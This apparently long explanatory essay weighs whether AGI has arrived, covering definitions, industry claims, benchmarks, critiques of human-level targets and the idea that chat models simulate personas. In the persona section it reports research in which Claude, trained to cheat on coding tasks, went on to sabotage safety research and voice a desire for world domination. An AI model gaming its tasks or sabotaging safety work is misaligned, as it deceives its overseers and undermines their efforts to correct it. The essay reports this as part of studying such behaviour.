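The circularity is the least serious of these, because people can agree on many examples of cognitive tasks before they agree on a definition. The comparison with gold identifies a real gap, but it also suggests filling that gap with more kinds of tests. A miner can tell pyrite from gold by testing more than color, because pyrite is brittle and much less dense. An imitation of intelligence that passed every further test would be much stranger than pyrite, which fails such tests.

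More tests would not settle the question for Feser, however, because he doesn't think it is empirical. He compares computers to stage magicians, whose tricks are only simulated magic, however convincing, because they use ordinary methods. Computers, he argues, respond to the physical form of symbols and never to their meaning, so they can only simulate intelligence. A reader of his blog asked whether this implies that there is anything specific computers will never be able to do. If it doesn't, the argument concerns whether machines understand and leaves open how capable they can become. Chen and colleagues need to answer the argument because they claim that the models are intelligent, but someone who defines AGI purely as capability does not need to.

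Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus rely heavily on evidence about performance, unlike Feser. Their article, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, is a longer version of their reply in *Nature*. They argue that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence in new situations, and that Chen and colleagues have weakened the term to mean success on known tests. Goertzel and Pennachin's early definition supports this account of the term's original meaning, since it required a system to learn to solve problems that were unknown when it was created.

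The best example from Quattrociocchi and colleagues is a study in which language models and people judged the reliability of news sources. The final classifications often agreed, but when the evidence was sparse or conflicting, people often lowered their confidence or withheld judgment, while the models stayed confident. Quattrociocchi's team concludes that similar outputs can come from different processes. But the researchers found the difference by examining more of the models' behavior, including how they handled uncertainty, so the study is a reason to test behavior more widely rather than to give up on it as evidence.

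The article also cites a forecast that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, but productivity, like employment, is weak evidence of what machines can do. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 seem to weaken the claim that current systems are unreliable in new situations. The complaint that these systems struggle with long tasks has held up better, given their results on the freelance projects.

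The philosopher P. D. Magnus objects to the question Chen and colleagues ask. In *Turing cycles* (2026), he calls human-level intelligence "a complicated grab bag of abilities" and so answers yes in one sense and no in another. He also notes that their article switches from "general intelligence" to "AGI", which many people use interchangeably with "superintelligence". His answer fits the evidence better than a plain yes, because by February 2026 there was a good case that the models had broad and often deep ability, but not that they could do almost every cognitive task people can.

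### What Brockman and Huang claimed

If Chen and colleagues are right, models released before Astra already had AGI. *AGI is Here*, which also defends this view, describes current systems as "minimum viable AGI", just general enough to deserve the label. It suggests that people should perhaps have started using the label when GPT-5 or Anthropic's Opus 4 came out.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was similarly vague about the date. At a press briefing he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to Siegler in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said that "in some ways" the AGI era had begun. He expected that either the previous model, Astra itself or the next model would cross most people's threshold for AGI. This is partly a prediction about how people will use the word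 "AGI", which could be tested with a survey but not with a benchmark.

Jensen Huang made a more definite claim but gave even less evidence to check. In a post on 6 September, he credited the achievement to training on 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, after an earlier, deleted version had said 300,000 (Fortune, 2026). He had made a similar claim in March, under a definition from the podcaster Lex Fridman, who asked when AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang answered, "I think we've achieved AGI", and added that Fridman had not said the company must keep its value forever (Fortune, 2026, in a separate report that month).

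A single popular product might meet that definition, so meeting it is little evidence of breadth. Huang put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero, according to R&D World. AGI could not have existed in March and then arrived in September unless he had changed the definition, and he did not give a new one. Shortly before the September post, he had dismissed the term as effectively meaningless, according to TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’*.

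Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Huang plainly did, since his post also promoted the chips. That doesn't make his claim false, but it is a reason not to accept it on his authority, and he offered no other support for it. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes Marcus's complaint of "no evidence and no definitions".

### Astra and the older tests

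Since neither man had named a test, the AGI Society checked Astra's results against tests that researchers had proposed. It cited scores of 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics), 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (computer use) and 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam (difficult academic questions). These scores cover several abilities, but the AGI Society noted that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on other proposed dimensions of general intelligence.

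For two of the older tests, Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the comparison relies on evidence from earlier GPT models. The Lovelace Test requires a machine to create something that its designers cannot explain from its design. Like Vannacci's demand, this has the weakness that a machine could pass because its designers understood it poorly.

The AGI Society also warns against pooling the achievements of different systems. Within days of the September statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. An unreleased model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and Astra then helped formalise and verify it. The proof still needed independent scrutiny, and even if it is correct, it doesn't show that Astra could have found it.

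In February, a reader raised a related worry in Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), asking what "it" refers to when people ask whether it is intelligent. The practical answer is to name a particular model and harness, and to credit that combination only with what it has done itself. The same applies to Chen and colleagues' argument about "current" models.

The AGI Society also included a list of ten tasks that Marcus cited in his response to Huang. It comes from a bet that Marcus and Brundage made on 30 December 2024. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet that AI would be able to do at least eight of the ten by the end of 2027. He staked a $20,000 charitable donation against Marcus's $2,000. Both agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality. They describe the tasks as spanning three levels of human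 ability:

| Human level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and explain its plot and characters; do the same for a new novel; write engaging short biographies and obituaries without invented facts; learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
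| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-caliber books; write Oscar-caliber screenplays; make Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries; convert arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

The terms deal with some of the problems in the September claims. A panel that both men accept will decide the result. The work cannot be split among ten completely separate systems, but some tailoring is acceptable, using roughly $1 million in computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task. The list leaves out physical work, partly so that the outcome doesn't depend on advances in robotics.

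The threshold of eight tasks is much higher than the human level in Chen and colleagues' sense. A system that completes all six ordinary and expert tasks still needs two of the four at the top level. Hardly anyone could do that, and most people could not do the expert tasks either. Forrester similarly objects that several of the tasks describe something closer to superintelligence. Completing eight tasks would be strong evidence of AGI under most definitions, but completing six would be no reason to deny that a system is AGI.

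According to *On Progress Toward AGI*, a physics forum thread, Marcus wrote around the time of Astra's release that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. Astra's results are relevant to at least two of them. One is the video-game task, because Astra was tested on ARC-AGI-3, although those games are much simpler than most commercial ones. The other is the mathematical task, because Astra worked on the Navier–Stokes proof, but the suggested standard for that task is success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.

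## The view that human level is the wrong target

Some critics doubt that there is a human level for machines to reach, or that reaching it would matter. Most people who argue about whether AGI has arrived assume that such a level exists. The critics give four reasons: machine skills grow unevenly, people are not general in the first place, the term has no fixed meaning, and the abilities that matter most may arrive before or after machines match people. Writers often combine these reasons, but they are worth separating because a reason to reject human level as an endpoint need not be a reason to reject it as a rough direction.

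### Uneven growth and cost

A machine that had acquired every human skill would probably not be much like a person. Grace (2015), in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, an essay for AI Impacts, points out that if skills develop independently and at different rates, a machine will be far past human level in many of them by the time it acquires the last. A "human-level" AI built in 2015 would already have been much better than people at arithmetic. Such a machine would match or beat people at everything. Most people would call that extremely superhuman, whereas "human-level" suggests an equal competitor.

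Suppose ten skills reach human level at random times over thirty years. On average, the last one reaches it after about 27 years, and by then the other nine have been at or above human level for an average of nearly 14 years. The gap would be smaller if the same advances in training raised many skills together. Some skills also have a ceiling. Nobody can be much better than a competent adult at telling the time, for example. But GPT-5's skills were already uneven. It got full marks for mathematics on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale and none for memory storage.

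This shows that human level isn't a single point at which machines and people are equals. But it is not a reason to reject human level as a direction of progress, because a machine that gains one of its missing skills gets closer to having all of them.

Grace also separates two machines that people tend to confuse, one that replicates human cognitive behavior at any cost and one that does so at the price of a human. The expensive one could arrive years earlier but would be much less exciting economically. GPT-6 Astra is a recent small-scale example. In the harness where it scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, it cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human players at most $18. If Astra's price halved every year, it would reach $18 in a little over four years, and if it fell tenfold every year, in about 15 months.

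Whether the definition should include cost depends on its purpose. Someone forecasting wages needs it, because few employers will pay nineteen times as much for the same work, but someone worried about a government that wants a thousand more weapons researchers may not need it, because the government might pay that much.

### Whether people are general

In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that he said people think of themselves as general, but "it's simply an illusion". He gave chess as an example, saying people play it badly because they lack the memory to search through many possible sequences of moves.

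Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to do well in every computable environment. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree. But he described the human brain as an approximate Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and concluded that it could in theory learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess at all.

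Two months later, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including LeCun, set out his side at length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They think that people who call humans general argue in a circle, defining generality by what humans can do and then finding that humans have it. Evolution made people good at what they needed to survive, such as walking and recognising objects. These tasks feel easy to us but are hard for computers, and the reverse is true of chess. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human player ever, but he is good only by human standards, since a programmer can write a much stronger chess program without great difficulty.

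Hassabis's point about Turing machines only weakly supports his view, because a 1990 laptop with unlimited time and memory could also run any program, and nobody thinks it was generally intelligent. His point about invention is stronger, because people learned to design aircraft and prove theorems even though evolution did not select them for either. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that people can quickly learn a wide range of things, so the remaining dispute is mainly about whether "general" should mean "wide-ranging" or "unlimited". The two men also disagreed less about the prospects of current systems than their exchange suggests. According to Fortune (2026), both said at Davos in January that large language models were not a path to human-level intelligence.

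Goldfeder and colleagues reply to Hassabis that people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems because their memory, time and attention are finite. That is true, but most of the rest are worthless. For example, ten yes-or-no facts have 1,024 combinations, so there are 2^1,024 rules for turning them into a yes-or-no answer. Fewer than 2^101 of these rules can be described in 100 bits or less, and nearly all the others can't be described in much less space than the full list of 1,024 answers. Those rules have no pattern, so no person or machine could use the answers they had seen to work out the rest.

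### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems are based on the same fact about patternless rules. Goldfeder and colleagues cite the theorems as the mathematical reason no system can be truly general.

Suppose a learner sees the labels of three mushrooms, each either edible or poisonous, and has to guess the label of a fourth. Four mushrooms can be labeled in 16 ways, and the three known labels leave only two, one with the fourth mushroom edible and one with it poisonous. If all 16 labelings were equally likely at the start, the remaining two are still equally likely, so every method of guessing is right half the time. *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies* makes the same point with a series of "hints" about an unknown function, none of which helps.

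Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) describe two general results in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. David Wolpert proved in 1996 that, averaged over all yes-or-no classification problems, every learner gets 50% of unseen examples right. Another theorem, which makes no assumption about how likely each problem is, shows that for every learner there is a problem on which it will probably do badly but another learner would get a perfect score.

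Wolpert's average gives a world where labels are random the same weight as one where poisonous mushrooms look alike. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, call this equal weighting absurd for any real situation, because the world is full of structure that a learner can exploit. The other theorem shows that every learner does badly on some problem, but people may never need to solve that problem.

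Goldblum and colleagues also tested how far real problems share structure. Trained neural networks could compress the labels in real datasets far below the size that random labels would need. The team then rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, into images and trained vision networks on them. Although the tables had no spatial structure, the networks learned patterns that provably carried over to new cases. Even untrained language models favored simple sequences over complex ones. These experiments show that a preference for simple patterns helps in very different fields, so the theorems are no obstacle to a system that is general across real-world tasks. The experiments don't show that one system can learn everything people can.

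Goldfeder and colleagues' second argument is that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so one that concentrates on a few tasks will beat it. This holds if the tasks have nothing in common, but a child who has learned to read doesn't have to learn again for each new book. They acknowledge that training on related tasks can help, but reply that tasks can also interfere with one another. Their best example of specialization is AlphaFold, which made dramatic progress in predicting the shapes of proteins because its developers designed it for that problem. They conclude that the same AI should not be used both to fold proteins and to fold laundry.

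That advice is sensible for anyone who knows in advance which task matters, but less useful for a task nobody has foreseen. A general system could also use AlphaFold as a tool, as a biochemist does, and Goldfeder and colleagues allow for combining specialists this way.

*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a forum essay, calls the no-free-lunch theorems uninteresting because nobody needs a machine that does well in all environments, only in most. It raises only the possibility that a broader theorem could show that generalising is very hard even across most environments. Such a theorem, if proved, would support a stronger argument by identifying a real obstacle to AGI.

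Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system has it if it can adapt to outdo people at any task they can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that people can't do. The measure is how fast the system learns new skills, which makes the proposal similar to Chollet's. They leave "useful" undefined. Their definition also covers every human task, so it is hardly narrower than the definitions it is meant to replace, although it requires only that a system be able to learn each task. Testers would also need a human baseline to tell whether a system outdoes people. Goldfeder and colleagues accept such baselines as a reference point in early development, but worry that relying on them will confine tests to human tasks.

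Their argument shows that human ability is limited and is not a natural stopping point for progress. But it gives little reason to stop working toward the human level, since a machine must match people at everything they do before it can outdo them at all of it.

### Relative to which tasks

Another objection is that a claim to AGI has no definite content until someone specifies which tasks it covers. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) tries to prove this. He treats AGI as a relation between five things: an agent, a family of tasks, the probability of each task, a way of scoring performance, and a budget of resources such as computing power and time. An agent has AGI relative to the other four if it satisfies nine axioms. Five require breadth, adaptation to a task, transfer of what the agent has learned, combination of skills, and robustness to small changes. The other four require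 autonomy, an advantage from using tools, well-calibrated confidence, and respect for constraints.

His main theorem is that the same agent can have AGI under one set of task probabilities and lack it under another. The proof assumes only that the agent does better on some task than on another. If the pass marks lie between its two scores, the agent passes when all the probability is on the task it does well and fails when it is all on the other. He doesn't check all nine axioms in the proof (good performance on a task doesn't guarantee that earlier learning helped, for instance), but choosing a suitable agent would probably fix that. A larger weakness is that a test with only one task is a strange test of breadth. The theorem shows that the choice of tasks can change the verdict, but it doesn't show that two reasonable choices would lead to different verdicts.

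Majumdar also argues that AGI is fragile. His breadth axiom lets an agent fail some fraction of its tasks, say 5%. An agent that fails 2% would no longer count as AGI if the mix of tasks changed so that 6% of the time it got a task it always fails, because its failure rate would rise to nearly 8%. He concludes that arbitrarily small changes in the mix can have this effect, but his proof needs a change larger than the permitted failure rate. If the hard task came up only 1% of the time, the agent would fail about 3% of its tasks and still pass. An arbitrarily small change could disqualify only an agent already at the limit.

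He adds that no computable procedure can certify AGI with complete reliability. Such results concern procedures that must give the right answer for every possible program. They don't rule out strong evidence about one system.

Formal measures that avoid comparison with humans also depend on someone's choices. *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) notes that a suitable choice of reference machine can make any agent optimal under Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes an alternative in its survey of definitions, which is to report which tasks any person, animal or machine can solve and how difficult a task it can manage on average. This needs no human level, but someone still has to choose the tasks.

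Many useful claims are relative in this way. A doctor who is competent in a city clinic might not be in a field hospital, so medical boards specify what they examine. Majumdar's result is a good reason to reject "this system is AGI" as a complete statement, but, as he says himself, it is no objection to a claim that includes the tasks, scoring and budget.

### A contested concept

Specifying the tasks would not end the argument if people disagree about which tasks should count. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* compares AGI to what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called essentially contested concepts. These are terms from politics, art and morality, such as "democracy", that competent speakers disagree about endlessly because they both describe and praise. "Intelligence" has several of the features Gallie listed: it is a term of praise, it has many components, new cases can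 change how people apply it, and people who use it differently know that others dispute their use.

This differs from vagueness, where people who agree on what baldness is may still hesitate over a borderline case. People with different ideas of democracy may disagree even about a central case. In 2023, when researchers claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in an early version of GPT-4, critics largely agreed with them about what the model could do but disagreed about whether that counted as general intelligence.

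The comparison with Gallie may be incomplete. He also required people who dispute a concept to recognise a shared example of it, and *Definitional alignment* leaves open whether AGI has one. The obvious candidate is the human mind, which Chen and colleagues use as their clear case of general intelligence, but LeCun denies that human intelligence is general. Still, the partial comparison supports the modest prediction that better test results alone will not settle whether AGI has arrived, and the response to Astra fits that prediction well.

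### Thresholds that matter more

The last argument is that human level may not be an important threshold, even if testers could define and measure it. An AI does not need all of a person's abilities to have large effects, because strength in some can make up for weakness in others. Chess programs beat grandmasters through search, although the grandmasters probably still judged positions better. Go programs that could beat any professional had a blind spot that much weaker players later learned to exploit. Anyone waiting for these programs to have every human Go skill would have been late to notice that they were superhuman at the game.

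The same could happen in AI research. Suppose AI systems did 80% of the work almost instantly and people did the rest at their old speed. Research would go five times as fast, or twenty times as fast if the share were 95%, even though no machine could replace a researcher. A machine as good as one researcher would add only as much as one new colleague, unless it was cheap to copy or worked much faster. The important change could therefore come before AI matches human researchers or some time after.

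Other effects have their own thresholds. A system that could break into most computer networks would be dangerous even if it could not follow the plot of a film. Many people think animals deserve moral consideration even though they fall far short of human ability, so whether a machine deserves it presumably does not depend on human-level skills either.

Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher who once sat on OpenAI's board, concludes that people should name the milestone they mean. Her examples include fully automated AI research, AI as adaptable as people, and AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, has proposed another milestone, described in *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026). An AI passes his "Economic Turing Test" for a job if it does the work and an employer hires it without knowing that it is an AI. By his definition,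 transformative AI arrives when systems pass the test for half of all jobs, weighted by the money involved. Several of these milestones still compare AI with people, but each does so for a stated purpose.

Of the four arguments, this one most weakens the case for using human level as a direction. A regulator who tracks how close a system is to general human ability could miss a narrow system that is already dangerous. The direction is still informative for broad systems, because a machine with most human abilities is more likely to have whichever one turns out to matter.

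### Seen from a distance

Defenders of the term can reply, as Chen and colleagues do, that a concept can have clear cases without an exact threshold. Nearly everyone would apply the term to a machine that could learn any job as quickly as a good employee.

A vague term can also be good enough while the goal is far away. For a driver leaving New York, "the Bay Area" is a good enough destination, because San Francisco and San Jose are about 50 miles apart and the route through Ohio is the same for both. Near the end of the drive, the term is no longer precise enough, because the driver has to choose between the two cities.

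Toner makes much the same point by comparing AGI to a cloud, which has a clear position from far away but no clear edge from inside. In the early 2000s, the term usefully distinguished a hoped-for general system from programs that could only read zip codes or filter spam. If machines had progressed smoothly from the level of a mouse to that of a chimp and then a person, they might have met the various definitions of AGI at about the same time. Their abilities are so uneven that they could meet those definitions many years apart. She thinks the term stopped being useful as early as 2022, when ChatGPT was already general in a meaningful sense but not at human level in most ways.

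In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd suggests judging a definition by whether it picks out an important concept. By that standard, "human level" is still useful for giving a newcomer a rough idea of what AI companies are trying to build. It works badly as a trigger for a law or a contract, because someone has to decide on a particular day whether the condition has been met. Fletcher and Khan report that filings in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI claimed GPT-4 was already a form of AGI. They also warn that a contractual threshold can reward a company for delaying declaring AGI or keeping its capabilities ambiguous.

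Policy still needs reference points, and these can be somewhat arbitrary. People don't become fit to vote overnight on their eighteenth birthday, but officials can apply the rule. Who chooses the criterion matters more than how arbitrary it is. *Definitional alignment* recommends asking who wrote a definition, who profits from the result of applying it, who certifies that result and who may revise the definition. A company can benefit from its own definition of AGI without the definition being wrong, but it should not also decide when its own system has met that definition.

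## Does it matter that chatbots are trained to simulate people?

An independent examiner applying one of these definitions would usually begin by questioning a chatbot. The answers come from a language model that learned to continue text people had written and now writes as one character, the helpful assistant. The way developers make these models affects what an examiner can conclude from a score, but people often infer too much from it. Some conclude that the model can't become more capable than the people it imitates, or that its reasoning is only an act. Others conclude that a machine that passes for a person must have a person's intelligence.

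### One predictor, many characters

In the influential essay *Simulators*, published in September 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, the pseudonymous writer Janus argued that a language model such as GPT-3 is a simulator, which predicts how a text will continue. Janus distinguished simulators from the three designs that, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten, people who worried about AI in the 2010s had mostly imagined: an agent that pursues a goal without further instructions, a genie that carries out orders, and an oracle that answers questions. In Janus's account, any of the three may appear as a character in the text a simulator produces.

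Janus compared the model to the laws of physics, which determine how both rocks and people move but are neither rocks nor people. Similarly, a model can write both sides of a quarrel without having a stake in either. So a model doesn't necessarily share the desires, knowledge or mistakes of a character it produces.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe a chatbot as playing a role, more like an improviser than an actor who has studied a part. They illustrate this with twenty questions. A person answering the questions picks an object at the start and sticks to it, but a chatbot that keeps no hidden notes does not pick one in advance. It gives answers consistent with its earlier ones, and when the guesser gives up, it names an object that fits them all. If asked to regenerate that reply, it may name a different object that fits equally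 well. Shanahan and colleagues think a chatbot's character is open in the same way, because many characters fit the conversation so far and each new line rules some of them out.

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, extend the idea of simulation beyond newly pretrained models to finished assistants. In their account, a model learns during pretraining to simulate a wide variety of characters, including real people, fictional ones and AI systems. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely explain how the finished product behaves.

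### What the persona model explains

The most striking evidence comes from narrow training that had broad effects. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter account of the same idea, describes training Claude to cheat on coding tasks. Claude then sabotaged safety research and expressed a desire for world domination. Cheating on code doesn't logically lead to wanting world domination, but someone who cheats unprompted is more likely than most people to be malicious, and the training apparently moved the Assistant towards that sort of character. When Anthropic explicitly asked for the cheating during training, so that it no longer implied malice, the desire for world domination disappeared. Marks and colleagues describe another case, in which a model that learned to use archaic names for birds went on to say that the United States has 38 states, which was true in the 1880s.

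Assistants also describe themselves as human, though nobody has an obvious reason to train them to. Claude wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies" when explaining why people crave sugar. A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a blazer and tie. Such slips make sense if the model builds the Assistant largely from human characters. Researchers have also found that a model uses some of the same internal patterns for the Assistant and for characters in its pretraining text.

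This is good evidence that personas shape an assistant's manner and values, but weaker evidence that they shape its abilities. Assistants have claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 despite being good at advanced mathematics, which is an odd combination in a person. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model is trying to portray a competent assistant and failing. That may be right, but a theory that attributes human-like behavior to the character and all other behavior to failed portrayal is hard to refute.

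Marks and colleagues don't know how much of an assistant's behavior the Assistant character explains. The possibilities range from a model with no more aims of its own than an operating system to one that has its own aims and uses the character as a mask. The researchers report an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message instead of replying to it. The message said that a coin flip would decide between two tasks. Heads meant a probability problem of a kind Claude tends to prefer, and tails meant writing a program to help poison a city's water supply. The message stopped just before the result. The model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, but across many such messages the version without post-training usually gave each result a probability near 50%.

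Post-training had therefore changed what the model predicted even outside the Assistant's lines. Marks and colleagues take this as evidence against the view that a finished model still only predicts text, but they don't think it is enough to choose among the other views. Anthropic also doubts whether the account will hold as post-training grows, although Marks and colleagues did not notice it becoming less accurate during 2025, when post-training expanded greatly.

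If post-training only selects a character, the Assistant's abilities must already have been present after pretraining, and its capability depends on how far learning to predict human text can take a model. But post-training may also build new abilities, in which case simulating people is only part of what the model has learned.

### Predicting text can be harder than writing it

The argument for a human ceiling is that a model learning to write what people would write gets no benefit from knowledge those people lacked, so it should stop improving once it matches them.

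In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) replies that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. One of his examples is a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. Suppose the primes all have two digits, the smaller comes first, and one line reads "7,387, 83, 89". The writer only had to pick 83 and 89 and multiply them. A model that predicts the line from left to right gets 7,387 first and has to find its factors. Trying each prime from 11 upwards would take 19 divisions.

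The training penalty, −log *p*, is lower for a model that can do this. A model that can't factor might assign equal probability to each of the 21 two-digit primes, which gives a penalty of −log(1/21), or about 3.0, for the first factor. A model that can factor gets a penalty close to zero. Training therefore pushes the model towards an ability that the writer of the list never needed. But although a computer can easily multiply two primes with hundreds of digits, nobody knows a practical way for today's computers to recover them from the product, and Yudkowsky didn't expect language models to manage it.

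More ordinary texts can also be harder to predict than to write. A scientist writing up an experiment reports what happened, while a model predicting the results section has to anticipate it. Authors spend days on paragraphs that the model must predict one token at a time. Learning from text that contains human mistakes doesn't limit the model's ability either, because predicting which mistake someone will make requires knowing that person well. A model that reproduces those mistakes need not be prone to them, just as an actress need not be prone to the mistakes she reproduces on stage.

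Yudkowsky went on to claim that the models' training task is harder than being a human. In a reply under the essay, one critic accepted that training a model to imitate people doesn't limit it to human ability, but rejected this comparison. The critic argued that people also predict what they will perceive, and that this task has no natural limit either. Physicists do a very hard version of it when they work out what a particle collider's detectors will record. The critic also argued that we can't infer much about what a limited system will learn from what its task would reward. People would profit from predicting lottery numbers, for example, but they can't do it. A model with limited computing power would waste it by trying to predict people's random slips, and the easiest way to predict their systematic errors may be to copy the process that produces them. Such a model could end up thinking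 more like a person than Yudkowsky expected.

The critic is right about the comparison, but the narrower argument still holds. Training a model to predict human text continues to reward improvement beyond the human level. How far a particular model gets depends on its size, data and design, which have to be studied separately.

### A chess model that beat its teachers

One experiment showed a modest way in which a model can outperform the people it imitates. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on records of games from the chess site Lichess. The models learned only to predict the next characters in the record, without a board, the rules or any reward for winning. One model trained only on games between players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500.

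Zhang and colleagues then estimated each model's rating from 300 games against Stockfish, a standard chess program. The first two models reached about 1500. One of them had been trained only on games by players rated no higher than 1000, so it gained 500 points. Under the usual rating formula, a player with a 500-point advantage should score about 95% against the weaker player. The third model did not surpass the players it was trained on.

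The gain depended on a setting called temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely continuations. Suppose that in some position players find the best move 40% of the time and otherwise make one of six blunders, each 10% of the time. A model that copies these frequencies exactly also finds the best move 40% of the time. A temperature of 0.5 usually means squaring each probability and rescaling the results to add up to 1. The best move then has a probability of 0.16 / (0.16 + 6 × 0.01), or about 73%. As the temperature approaches zero, this probability approaches 100%.

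A low temperature thus works like a majority vote among the players. Zhang and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, a model that exactly copies the average of its teachers can't beat the best of them, but a model that samples at a low temperature can if the teachers' mistakes differ enough. If 60% of players make the same mistake, though, the model will make it nearly every time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model gained nothing because stronger players' moves varied less. In their view, a player rated 1000 can be treated as a noisy version of one rated 1500, but a player rated 1500 can't be treated as a noisy version of one rated 2000.

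This disproves the claim that an imitator can never beat everyone it imitates, but it doesn't show that imitation leads to new ideas. Zhang and colleagues say that their effect removes errors and gives no evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert couldn't.

### Training on reward

Developers no longer rely on imitation alone. A reviewer of Yudkowsky's essay remarked that by 2024 it no longer mattered in practice what a model could learn purely from predicting human text, because developers were also using artificial data and other kinds of training. Reinforcement learning removes the main premise of the ceiling argument because it rewards answers that work rather than ones that resemble human writing.

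Games show most clearly that training with rewards can make a system better than people. Marks and colleagues cite neural networks that started from random settings and reached superhuman strength at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi without seeing any human games. These networks had no human characters to imitate, so their skill could not have come from playing a persona.

It is less clear how much reward adds to a language model already trained on most of the internet. Some developers think post-training mainly draws out abilities the model already had. For instance, a model fresh from pretraining may be able to write excellent code but often writes mediocre code because mediocre code is common. Marks and colleagues cite evidence on both sides. In one study, models struggled to learn ciphers that were rare in their pretraining data, which suggests that post-training adds little. In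 another, small models trained on difficult chess puzzles seemed to gain a new ability.

Pretraining doesn't cap a model's abilities at the human level, so a model could exceed that level even if post-training mostly draws out abilities it already has. A model can also combine knowledge from many writers that no single one of them had. GPT-6 Astra's efficiency on ARC-AGI-3 is hard to reconcile with a general rule that models trained on human text can't outperform people, although it doesn't show which part of the training was responsible.

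### Simulated storms and simulated sums

A different objection is that even when a model gets the right answers, it isn't reasoning, because it only simulates someone reasoning. Searle defended a version of this in 1980, when he introduced the term "strong AI". He pointed out that a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet, and asked why anyone should expect a simulation of thinking to think.

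In John Searle's best-known thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a book of rules. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man matches the shapes of the characters to the rules and passes back answers as good as a native speaker's, without understanding any of them. Searle concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding, because a program works only on the form of symbols.

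A simulation can produce the same result as the real thing when that result is information. A simulated storm makes no one wet because it contains no water, but a simulated calculation can give a correct answer. If a model continues a story in which a bookkeeper multiplies 347 by 28 and gets 9,716, the bookkeeper is fictional, but the product is correct and a real bookkeeper could use it. Similarly, a program that simulates a grandmaster's moves well enough will beat real opponents.

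If reasoning means the ability to get reliably from premises to conclusions, it is like the sum. Searle could accept this, since he stipulated that the room could answer questions in Chinese as well as a native speaker. His argument may show that understanding requires something more, though philosophers still disagree about that. But he designed the example so that no test of the answers could detect whether the room understood Chinese. His argument therefore sets no limit on what a machine can do, and neither does Feser's argument about symbols.

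The objection is more useful as a warning that a text can depict reasoning that nobody did. A crime writer who chose the murderer in advance can have the detective reach the right name through impressive deductions that might be useless on a real case. Similarly, a language model's written reasoning sometimes doesn't determine its answer. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, the model wrote in its reasoning that this was correct, but then began its answer with "No" and called the equation incorrect before correcting itself.

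An examiner can change the inputs to test whether a model is calculating or only appears to be. If a bookkeeper simulated by the model can correctly multiply 347 by 29, and any other pair of numbers the examiner picks, then something in the model is doing multiplication.

### Passing for a person

Turing proposed his test in 1950 as a way to decide whether machines could count as intelligent. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine, and both try to convince the interrogator that they are the human. Turing liked the method because the questions could cover almost any field of human endeavour. He thought that if interrogators could not tell the two apart, they would have no grounds for calling the human intelligent but not the machine. He also predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after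 five minutes.

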